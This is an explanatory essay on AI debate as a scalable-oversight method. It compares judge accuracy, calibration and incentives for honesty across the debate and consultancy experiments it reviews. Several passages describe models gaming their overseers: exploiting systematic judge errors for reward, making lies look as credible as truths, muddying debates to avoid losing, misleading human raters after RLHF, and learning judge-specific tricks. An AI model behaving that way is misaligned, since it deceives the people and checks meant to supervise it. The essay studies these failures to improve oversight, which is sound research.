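# Measuring the success of AI debate by judge accuracy or by incentives

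## How AI debate works and what could count as success

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. The name causes some confusion because machine-learning researchers also use "debate" for a technique in which several models discuss a problem and then take a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes the two because the group discussions have no judge.

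Most experiments on debate have measured how often the judge reaches the right answer. Some proponents think this is the wrong measure, and that debate should be evaluated by whether it rewards debaters for being honest.

### Rewarding work that nobody can check

Developers train language models partly by reward. A model produces an answer, a person or another model scores it, and training makes similar answers more likely if the score is high. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people do the scoring, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does.

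Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how well a person can supervise them. On the easiest tasks, a person can show the machine what to do. On harder ones, such as making a robot do a backflip, people cannot demonstrate the behaviour but can recognise it. On still harder tasks, the supervisor cannot reliably judge even a finished and explained answer, because it may contain a flaw too subtle to spot.

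On tasks of this last kind, training rewards whatever looks right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes what tends to follow. The model learns to exploit systematic errors in its judge, so its reward climbs while its work gets worse. If the judge consistently overrates long answers, for example, the model learns to write long answers, whereas random errors only add noise. The problem grows as the model becomes more capable than the judge, and a developer who uses last year's model to score next year's starts with that gap. The search for methods that still work under these conditions is called scalable oversight, and debate is the best-known candidate.

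### One debate, step by step

In the simplest version, both models receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and names a winner, and each model receives its reward.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than every consideration about every destination, and both players choose their replies to target the other's weakest point. If Alice tries to switch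 to Hawaii partway through, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska.

The payoffs are zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments, a judge model casts eight independent votes. If six favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In general, a reward of *r* for her means 1 − *r* for him. These rewards add up to one, so the game is strictly constant-sum, but subtracting a half from each gives +0.25 and −0.25 without changing the incentives. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both players whenever both behaved honestly, but saw a danger that two players with a shared interest could agree on a consistent set of lies.

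In the original design, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Many experiments instead assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, because researchers who know the correct answer want to see how well a lie can persuade the judge.

### What to compare a debate with

A judge's score after a debate means little without another score to compare it with. The simplest comparison is direct judging, in which the judge answers the question without help from a stronger model. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) would like any oversight method to improve on direct judging. This is easy in some experiments where only the debaters can read the passage, because a judge working alone is missing most of the evidence and almost any assistance will help.

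The second comparison is assigned consultancy. The experimenters give a single model an answer, which is wrong half the time, and the model argues for it to the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a worst-case version of RLHF, with one expert, no opponent, and a judge who cannot tell whether the expert is truthful. Ordinary RLHF does not order a model to defend falsehoods, but the experimenters do so to bring out a kind of deception that training might produce by itself. As Kenton and colleagues conceded in 2024, the comparison favors debate, because a debate always gives the judge some case for the truth, while assigned consultancy does so only half the time.

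In open consultancy, the single model argues for whichever answer it chooses. Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that researchers should use it instead of assigned consultancy. He reasoned that assigned consultancy beats a coin toss only if the best case for the correct answer is more convincing to the judge than the best case for the incorrect one. But if it is, a consultant that has learned to be as convincing as possible, and that knows how convincing each case would be, will choose the correct answer because arguing for it earns more reward. This holds even for a consultant that would rather deceive.

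A commenter on Roger's post replied that the inequality can't be taken for granted. A layman who hears only one side may find an argument that the square root of three is rational just as plausible as one that it is irrational. In a debate, the layman hears both arguments together, and only one can win.

Whether debate appears to succeed can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a judge believes every adviser without checking, and the adviser's own answers are right 90% of the time. The judge would score 90% under open consultancy, where the adviser argues for its own answer, and 50% under assigned consultancy, where the adviser is told to argue for the correct answer only half the time. A judge who scored 80% with debate would do 30 points better than under assigned consultancy but 10 points worse than under open consultancy.

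### Help for the judge, or a training game

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, distinguish two possible uses of an oversight method. The first is to catch false statements when a decision is being made. Someone runs a debate on the question, the judge reads it, and only the correctness of the verdict matters. The second is to train a model. The verdicts of many debates become rewards, in the hope that training on them produces a model for which honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues mainly had training in mind. They note that once training is over, a user needs only the debaters' opening answers and can skip the debate.

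Much of the evidence comes from inference-only tests, in which researchers prompt existing models to debate without training them on the result. These tests directly measure how much debate helps the judge, but they are much less direct evidence about the training game, as Kenton and colleagues said of their own 2024 study. The theory behind debate applies only to debaters that have finished training against the judge, which prompted models have not done. Developers had also already trained the models in that study to be honest, which may handicap whichever one is instructed to lie. An inference-only test makes debate look better than it is when the dishonest debater lies clumsily, and worse than it is when the honest debater overlooks the decisive rebuttal. Both may happen often in the same test.

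In a comment on the forum post *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Roger wrote that he most wanted to know whether a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible, and free to choose its side, would learn to argue for what it believes or for whatever is easier to defend. Experimenters can't find this out by prompting, because they never reward a prompted model for making the better choice.

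Judge accuracy matters for training because the judge's verdicts are the reward. But the same accuracy can create different incentives, depending on where the errors fall. Suppose a judge sides with the honest debater in 75% of debates. If the errors are random, honesty earns an average reward of 0.75 and lying earns 0.25, so training favours honesty on every question. If the errors all fall on one recognisable type of question, a model that learns to recognise that type does best by lying there and telling the truth elsewhere. Training against the judge is a very good way to find such errors, but the accuracy figure doesn't show where they are.

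### Four measures

**Judge accuracy** is the share of questions on which the judge's final verdict is correct. With two possible answers, guessing gives 50%. Elasky and colleagues point out that accuracy can mislead when right and wrong answers are unequal in number, because a judge who approves every answer will score well if most are right.

**The trend with debater strength** is how judge accuracy changes as the debaters improve. Researchers usually measure strength by Elo rating, a skill score borrowed from chess and computed from wins and losses; a debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues called rising accuracy a key objective of scalable oversight. It matters because developers plan to build models stronger than today's. But an Elo rating measures persuasiveness on either side of a question, so stronger debaters are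 also better at arguing for wrong answers, and only experiments can show whether accuracy rises overall.

**Calibration** is the match between a judge's stated confidence and how often the judge is right. Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts at 90% confidence and ten at 60%, and gets seven of the first ten right and six of the second. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the average gap, called the expected calibration error, is 10 points, or 0.10. A second judge who also gets thirteen of the twenty right, but reports 65% confidence every time, has an error of zero.

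Calibration matters most to people who prefer no answer to a confident wrong one. Sam Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a protocol suited to this preference, in which the judge may decide that one debater argued much better and still report 50–50 because neither side made a complete case. Rewards depend on the judge's confidence, so an overconfident judge rewards weak arguments too much. Calibration alone is not enough, because a judge who says 50% to every question and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but useless.

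**Whether honesty is the best strategy** is a question about equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Proponents of debate hope that both players are honest in every such equilibrium. Experimenters cannot observe this directly, so they measure the honest win rate, which is how often the debater arguing for the true answer wins. The less skilled the dishonest debater, the less informative this rate is. Michael and colleagues warned that their accuracy figures might be high partly because the human debaters who lied never found the strategies that would make debate fail.

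When one debater argues for the truth and the other for a falsehood, the honest debater wins exactly when the judge is right, so judge accuracy equals the honest debater's win rate. The agent score difference, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues proposed as a replacement for judge accuracy, is also equivalent to it when evenly matched debaters speak simultaneously. The measures can differ when a single model addresses the judge, or when the debaters choose their own sides. In a standard two-sided debate, whether a test of accuracy is also a test of incentives depends on how good the debaters are, and above all on how hard the dishonest one has searched for a lie that persuades the judge.

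### Both standards in the 2018 paper

Irving and colleagues based their case for debate on the claim that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They hoped that, if this claim holds, both players will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium, and training will come close to such an equilibrium. They supported this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, but said that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

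Their one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Language models of the time could not hold a debate, and few systems were more capable than people at anything worth arguing over. The experiment therefore used debaters that knew more than the judge as a substitute for debaters that were more capable, as OpenAI's post *AI safety via debate* (2018) explains. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. The researchers trained it in advance to name a digit from six random nonzero pixels, or four in a second version, and then kept it fixed. Without help from debaters, it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four.

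Two debaters who could see the whole image each declared a digit, one true and one false. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time. They could choose pixels to mislead the judge, but they could not fake one. The debater whose digit the judge rated more likely at the end won.

The debaters chose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method used in Go programs, with 10,000 simulated continuations per move and full access to the judge. The researchers also gave the liar an advantage by playing out all nine false digits for each image and counting a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. The honest debater still won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

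| | Six pixels | Four pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| Honest win rate, liar declares a digit in advance | 88.9% | 85.2% |
| Honest win rate, liar declares nothing | 74.4% | 59.7% |

The headline gain overstates the benefit of debate, because the unaided judge had to pick one digit out of ten while the judge of a debate chose between only two. The last row of the table gives a fairer comparison, since the debate judge there also picks from all ten digits, and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. Measured this way, debate adds 15 percentage points instead of 29.5 with six pixels, and 11.5 instead of 37 with four. Irving and colleagues reasonably regarded the version with declared answers as closer to the intended game, since a liar who has committed to an answer cannot change it to suit the evidence, but the judge's accuracy in that version is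 still not comparable with the unaided judge's.

The judge's mistakes were fairly scattered when it saw random pixels, but in debate the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of the rules, which let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest player could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Even if the cause is specific to this game, the clustering is a small example of errors that a player can learn to aim for.

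Judge accuracy and incentives have both been used as standards for debate from the beginning. Irving and colleagues present 88.9% as the judge's accuracy in their abstract, but their results table calls the same figure the honest win rate. They add that an honest player who can beat any liar shows that honesty is the optimal strategy. Six months later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) also used both standards. It described truth-telling at equilibrium as debate's central assumption and the boost to the classifier's accuracy as promising initial evidence. Proponents who now appeal to incentives are returning to the original claim, so it is unfair to accuse them of inventing it after disappointing results. They also cannot dismiss judge accuracy as a standard brought in by critics, because it appears in the original abstract. Calibration and the trend with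 debater strength have less precedent, since Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment measured neither.

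## Human debaters and human judges on a reading test

Irving and colleagues' digit game made the judge weaker than the debaters by hiding most of the picture. Researchers at New York University later did the same with short stories, using human debaters to stand in for future AI systems that would know far more than their judges. In their first two experiments, arguments gave human judges no measurable help. In a third, which hid the story completely and used competitive debaters, judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with assigned consultancy.

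### Hiding the story

All three experiments took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test built to be hard to answer by skimming. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts, mostly science fiction stories, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The question writers read each text in full and earned bonuses for questions that careful readers got right and hurried readers got wrong. To find out which questions hurried readers got wrong, Pang and colleagues gave five people 45 seconds per question to search the text. Most of the five answered incorrectly on half of the questions, and those questions make up the test's hard subset. With unlimited time, the majority vote of new readers was right on 89.1% of a sample of hard questions.

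A reading test suits debate because the experimenters know the answers, and the evidence is all in a text too long to quote in full. They can make an ordinary reader weaker than the debaters just by withholding the story. The judge sees only the passages the debaters quote. Software checks that each quotation is genuine, so a debater can quote selectively or misinterpret a line but cannot invent one. General knowledge is little help to the judge because the stories are fiction.

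### Arguments that added nothing to the quotations

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let 194 judges, recruited online, see the full story for only 90 seconds. They also hired 14 experienced writers, who each argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters and picked up to three quotations in support. A writer earned 10 cents when a judge accepted a correct answer and 50 cents when a judge accepted a wrong one, since wrong answers are harder to defend. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments.

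On the largest group of questions, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations added, and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order by accuracy on the remaining questions. The quotations helped, but adding arguments did not improve accuracy further. Parrish and colleagues suggested a possible reason, which is that the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in a misleading argument. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after being misled.

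The follow-up supplied the missing rebuttals. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, hired new writers to attack the arguments from the first study. They also chose better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 from a pilot, and allowed up to five minutes for each judgment. This time the judges could abstain. At first the payments made abstaining worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, and later for anyone less than 75% sure. These were the results once judges had seen the second round of material:

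| | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only, 60% threshold | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations and arguments, 60% threshold | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations only, 75% threshold | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations and arguments, 75% threshold | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals made a significant difference. Bad writing probably wasn't the reason, since Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and each type averaged above 7 out of 10. They thought some of the questions contributed to the result because both answers could be partly right, for example when a question asked about the mood of a story.

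Michael and colleagues offered other explanations when they designed their own experiment. A judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debaters. The judges also couldn't ask questions, and a writer who made a false claim never had to defend it in another round. These are good reasons to doubt that the two studies tested debate as Irving and colleagues had imagined it. But the studies did include a demanding comparison, in which judges saw the evidence from both sides without the arguments, and adding the arguments didn't make judges more accurate.

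### Competitive debaters against a lone expert

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. The judges never saw the stories. The researchers used only questions from the hard subset and dropped any that earlier readers thought a sentence or two could settle.

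The two debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each turn was limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, and could also question the debaters. In assigned consultancy, the judge did the same with a single expert, who had twice the space.

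The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge prolonged the session. A judge who says 50% scores −1 whichever answer is right. A judge who says 99% scores about −0.01 if right and −6.6 if wrong. Over many debates, judges score best by reporting what they believe. Michael and colleagues also ran both formats with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in place of the human experts, with people judging every session.

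| | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Calibration error | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, human experts | 154 | 84% | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| Assigned consultancy, human experts | 96 | 74% | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| Debate, GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| Assigned consultancy, GPT-4 | 76 | 80% | 0.17 | −1.16 |

With human experts, judges were ten points more accurate in debate than in consultancy (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with four for consultancies. The debaters revealed only 3.5% of a story on average, so the judges were not reading the whole story piece by piece. Dan Valentine, who worked on a later study with model debaters, reported in a forum comment that a GPT-4 judge given the human transcripts also scored higher on debate than on consultancy.

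The result is encouraging but fragile. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, by which time the participants had far more practice with debate. When they adjusted for differences between judges, the gap remained significant, but only just (p = 0.0487). The judge of a debate also sees quotations from both sides, which the first Parrish study had already shown to help without any argument. Michael and colleagues had no condition that could separate the effect of the quotations from that of the arguing, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the arguing.

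### From weak debaters to skilled ones

Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised judge accuracy from 78% to 84% under debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% under consultancy. Michael and colleagues read this as evidence that debate improves and consultancy gets worse as the experts become more capable, which is the trend proponents of debate hope for. However, the GPT-4 results did not differ significantly from the human ones, and two levels of skill are weak evidence of a trend.

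GPT-4 also differed from the human experts in ways that may not apply to other models. In its debates, 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also poor at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time. Later experiments on the same test, including one in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024), compared model debaters over a wider range of skill.

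The researchers also examined every human session that ended in a wrong verdict, and often found more than one cause. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The researchers expect this problem to get worse with more skilled consultants. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater did not make good use of the available evidence, which greater skill should correct. Judges also made mistakes, missing a clear argument from the honest side in 38% of the failed debates and stopping after one round or immediately after changing their minds in 33%.

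These percentages come from only about 25 failures of each kind. The forecast for debate also includes the benefit of a better honest debater but not the harm from a better dishonest one, and Michael and colleagues accept that only further experiments can show which matters more. They also note that their experts knew more than the judges but were not better at reasoning, and that results on short stories may not carry over to science or politics. Another limit they list is that their judges started with no strong opinion, so the study could not show how debate affects people who are already confident and wrong. Experiments on judges' confidence addressed that question in 2026.

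### The case for a judge that knows when it is unsure

At 84% accuracy, about one verdict in six is wrong, and a developer who trained on these verdicts would reward a lie in each of those cases. The errors arguably do much less harm if the judge knows which verdicts are doubtful. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research, Michael (2024) includes calibration among debate's goals because a calibrated judge can avoid harmful mistakes on questions it can't settle.

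Suppose a judge can correctly settle 40 questions out of 100. It is easily misled on the other 60 and, when forced to choose, picks the false answer on 40 of them. Its accuracy is 60%. Worse, a debater who lies on those 60 questions wins two times in three, so training teaches it to lie on them. Now suppose the judge recognises that it can't settle those 60 and gives each answer a 50% probability. Both debaters then receive half the reward whatever they say. Training favours honesty on the 40 questions the judge can settle and favours neither honesty nor lying on the rest. If a coin flip decided the unsettled questions, the judge's accuracy would still be only 70%, but lying would no longer earn a higher reward than honesty on any question.

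A developer can discard doubtful verdicts or give them less weight in training, and someone using a debate to make a decision can decline to act on them. Michael and colleagues say this lets debate "fail gracefully" when the arguments become too complex for the judge to follow.

The drawback is that the model learns nothing from the unsettled questions, which may be the ones people most need help with. Michael and colleagues also point out that a cautious judge gives up some of the power of the original proposal. Irving and colleagues wanted a debater's failure to refute a claim to count as evidence for it, but a judge who insists on positive proof will leave many such claims undecided.

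The reply depends on judges recognising their weak verdicts, and the second Parrish study offers some evidence that they can. Among judges who saw the arguments, raising the threshold for an answer from 60% to 75% cut wrong verdicts by 7.4 percentage points and correct ones by 7.5. The verdicts they gave up were therefore right only about half the time, and a developer would want to lose verdicts like these. The comparison is rough because the judges worked under the two thresholds at different times. Their accuracy on the questions they did answer also did not change significantly. The judges needed encouragement to abstain, and several said they had avoided it because they disliked looking indecisive.

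Michael and colleagues' figures are less reassuring. The expected calibration error of final verdicts was lower in human debates (0.11) than in human consultancies (0.17). Part of that difference may be noise, since small samples tend to inflate this measure and there were fewer consultancies than debates. Judges of human debates were somewhat too cautious when their confidence was below 90%, which does little harm, but judges in every format were overconfident above 90%. When the judge of a human debate was at least 95% sure, the verdict was right only 88% of the time, four percentage points above the average for all verdicts.

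Without the penalty for length, judges of human debates averaged between −0.75 and −0.8. A judge with the same accuracy who said 84% every time would have averaged −0.63, so by this measure the judges' stated confidence was less useful than one fixed figure. However, nobody could have known in advance that 84% was the right figure, and under the logarithmic rule a few very confident mistakes lower the average sharply. A developer could correct for the overconfidence by treating every verdict above 95% as if it were 88%, but this would work only while judges stayed overconfident to the same degree.

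### Debaters rewarded for the judge's confidence

Training debaters could break the pattern, because a judge's calibration depends on the debates as well as on the judge. Michael and colleagues note that their judges relied on a sense of how the debaters behaved and how skilled they were. Suppose a judge has learned that an unrebutted claim backed by a genuine quotation is true nine times in ten, and reports 90% accordingly. Debaters who are rewarded more when the judge is more confident will learn to make false claims look the same. If such claims are then true only seven times in ten, a judge who still reports 90% is far too confident.

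The human debaters had some incentive of this kind, because their place on a leaderboard depended on the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to their answer. But a debater gained 0.85 by moving the judge from 50% to 90%, and only 0.14 more by moving the judge to 99%. The incentive can be much stronger in training. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, rewarded a debater model by the difference between the judge model's logits for the two answers, which is the natural logarithm of the odds the judge gives to the debater's side. Under that rule, moving the judge from 50% to 90% earns 2.2, and moving it to 99% adds another 2.4. The debater therefore has most to gain in the range where Michael and colleagues' judges were already overconfident.

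*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence that training on human approval can mislead the people who give it. In its experiments, which included questions from QuALITY, RLHF made a model better at convincing human evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. That model had no opponent. In a debate, any increase in the judge's confidence in one answer hurts the other debater, who has a strong incentive to challenge that answer. This safeguard depends on the opponent finding the flaw, and the honest debaters in the human study often missed evidence that would have helped them.

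Developers can also keep retraining the judge as the debaters improve, as the Anthropic researchers planned to do using questions with known answers. This should restore the judge's calibration on similar questions. But debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows, and on those the developer has to hope that the judge's confidence remains reliable.

In earlier human debates about physics puzzles, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found that a liar could build a long argument in which neither side could locate the mistake. The Anthropic plan allowed debates to go undecided partly for this reason. But even with a perfectly calibrated judge, a liar who would lose a clear debate and earn almost nothing can still get half the reward by making the debate impossible to follow. Michael and colleagues did not find this to be a significant problem with their stories, though, unlike in the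 physics debates, their debaters could quote the text and their judges could ask questions.

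## Stronger model debaters on the same reading test

The human experiments compared only two levels of debating skill, but language models can argue thousands of debates at many levels. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used 20 model debaters and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. Under assigned consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Some proponents now think the upward trend in judge accuracy under debate is better evidence for debate than any single accuracy figure.

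### Twenty debaters in a tournament

Khan and colleagues used questions from QuALITY's hard subset and showed the story to the debaters but not the judge. The two debaters wrote at the same time for three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument. A consultant had up to 300 words, so judges could read the same amount in both formats. As in the human experiments, software checked the quotations, and the researchers told judges to trust only the genuine ones.

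The debaters came from four language models, and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo was the most persuasive. To vary each model's skill, the researchers used best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions of an argument and a second model that hasn't read the story picks the most persuasive one. A debater that uses the best of 16 arguments is usually stronger than one that uses its first attempt. Some debaters also revised their arguments in response to critiques, which helped less. Neither method requires knowing the right answer, so a developer could use both on questions that nobody can answer.

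The debaters then met in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo. Opponents argued each question twice, swapping sides, so that neither benefited from getting the easier answer. The researchers chose Elo ratings that predicted the results as closely as possible. If one debater is rated *a* and its opponent *b*, the first should win this share of debates:

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

They also rated each debater separately for arguing correct and wrong answers. When a debater argues against a copy of itself, judge accuracy under the formula depends only on the difference between these two ratings. If a debater is rated 200 points higher on the correct side, the honest copy should win 76% of debates. But if the debater gains 100 points on both sides, the difference stays the same, and so does judge accuracy.

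In the tournament, debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when arguing for the correct answer. The researchers then had each debater argue against itself on 400 new questions. Judge accuracy was strongly correlated with the debater's overall rating.

In the comparison of debate with the baselines, the debaters and consultants were GPT-4-Turbo models that picked the best of 16 arguments. The model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo.

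| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 92.5% when it could read the story, so debate recovered about 60% of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing the story. The human test covered only 47 questions, although 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on them. Debate led consultancy by ten points, the same margin Michael and colleagues had found with human debaters. Judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than those who read a finished debate. People judged only the strongest debaters, so the evidence for a trend comes entirely from model judges.

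The human judges also knew fairly well when they were unsure. Keeping only the debate verdicts given with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. If anything, the human judges were underconfident. GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident when it judged the same debates, which is a problem for anyone who wants to discard a model judge's doubtful verdicts and train on the rest.

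### Why persuasive consultants made the judge worse

Khan and colleagues suggest that consultancy got worse because RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers and poor at defending wrong ones. Selecting for persuasiveness could therefore improve the arguments for wrong answers more. In their data, consultants arguing for wrong answers did gain more from best-of-N sampling than those arguing for correct answers.

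Arithmetic also explains part of the fall. A judge who always agrees with an assigned consultant is right only 50% of the time, and one who agrees 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time, even if every disagreement is with a consultant assigned the wrong answer. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, Khan's judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Once consultants win more than half the time, every further win lowers the judge's maximum possible accuracy. Debate has no such limit because one debater always wins, however persuasive both are.

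The decline still shows a real danger that a judge may believe whatever a skilled adviser argues. But much of the decline could be specific to a judge that was too ready to agree. The contrast between rising judge accuracy with debate and falling accuracy with consultancy is therefore less impressive than it looks, and the case for debate has to rest mainly on the rise.

### Training debaters to win

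Best-of-N sampling can only choose among arguments that the model already tends to write. If a model would produce an especially effective lie once in 10,000 attempts, 16 samples have about a 0.16% chance of including it. Training can make such a lie common, so training debaters is a harder test of whether persuasion favours the truth.

An early attempt, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, did not find the trend. Radhakrishnan used reinforcement learning to train debaters based on Claude 2. Each side made one argument without seeing the other's. The debaters' Elo ratings rose with training, but judge accuracy was not strongly related to those ratings. Radhakrishnan thought this was probably because the models' abilities were limited. Accuracy did rise from 73.1% to 77.7% as the judge trained on questions with known answers. Both figures are averages over the same set of debaters,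 so the gain came from a better judge. A judge trained without seeing the arguments stayed at about 67%.

Arnesen and colleagues did find a trend after training. They first retrained their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, because it agreed too readily and its stated probabilities were overconfident. Before retraining, it sided with their consultant 72% of the time, even though the consultant had not yet trained against it. Retraining the judge on verdicts that people had given in the two earlier studies made it more accurate and better calibrated.

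The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They first learned to imitate debates from the earlier studies, then trained with a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

To produce the pairs, the researchers had one debater write two opening speeches for the same side. The debate continued separately from each opening, and the debater again wrote two versions of its second speech, which gave four complete debates. At the end of each debate, the judge reported its confidence in the debater's answer. Each second speech's score was the judge's confidence in the one debate it appeared in, and each opening speech's score was the average across its two debates.

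Standard DPO records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches scored *r*₁ and *r*₂, training aimed for a model that prefers the first with this probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

Scores of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of 80%, while 0.61 and 0.60 give 52%, so a speech that was barely better had little effect. The researchers also tried a log-odds reward like Radhakrishnan's. Debaters trained that way won 42% of debates against debaters trained on the plain probability. At least in this setting, a developer worried about encouraging overconfident verdicts can therefore avoid the log-odds reward without getting weaker debaters.

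After training, the debater beat the version trained only by imitation 82.5% of the time. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points on 433 test questions (p < 10⁻⁶). This is small for such a large gain in skill, so much of what the debaters learned must have made wrong answers more persuasive as well. But the correct side gained more, even though nobody had told the debaters which answers were correct.

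### How much of the gain needs a debate

Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of assigned consultancy. In the ordinary form, the judge reads one consultant's arguments. In ensembled consultancy, the judge evaluates a consultant for each answer separately, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' arguments together, but neither consultant sees what the other wrote.

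| | Judge accuracy, average over training |
|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Double consultancy closed seven points of the nine-point gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from letting the judge see a case for each answer. Seeing the debaters respond to each other added little, and debates with only one speech per side, which leave no chance to reply, produced equally accurate verdicts.

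Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected the verdict. This fits poorly with the theory behind debate, since Irving and colleagues expected the honest debater to win by exposing the flaws in a lie. Either the debaters did not write useful rebuttals or the judge did not benefit from them.

Debate had one apparent advantage over double consultancy. Its judges became more accurate as the debaters trained, while none of the consultancy formats showed a clear trend. But a significant trend in one format and an insignificant trend in another do not prove that the two trends differ.

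The one-speech experiment provides better evidence because debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, who reads one argument for each answer. The only difference is that debaters trained to beat an opponent, whereas consultants trained to convince a judge who heard nobody else. Judge accuracy started out the same for both. In the second half of training, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant, although the difference from the final consultant was not significant. Training against an opponent seems to have made the debaters' arguments more informative, even when their opponents never got to reply.

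Changes in their writing fit this explanation. The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start of training. The consultants quoted less and repeated themselves, and by the end 98% of the quotations in their second speeches came from their first. The debaters' skill also carried over to a different judge, an untrained GPT-4o. Across successive versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultant. The consultants had apparently learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained against, which is an early stage of judge hacking.

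Arnesen and colleagues also had the debater, before its preference training, choose which answer it would rather defend. It chose the correct answer 66% of the time, so a judge who always accepted its choice would have been less accurate than the judge in debate, who was right 77% of the time. On the questions where it chose the wrong answer, the judge of a debate was still right 65.7% of the time. Debate therefore did better than something close to open consultancy, but the researchers had trained the model to argue rather than to answer questions, and a model trained to answer might have chosen better.

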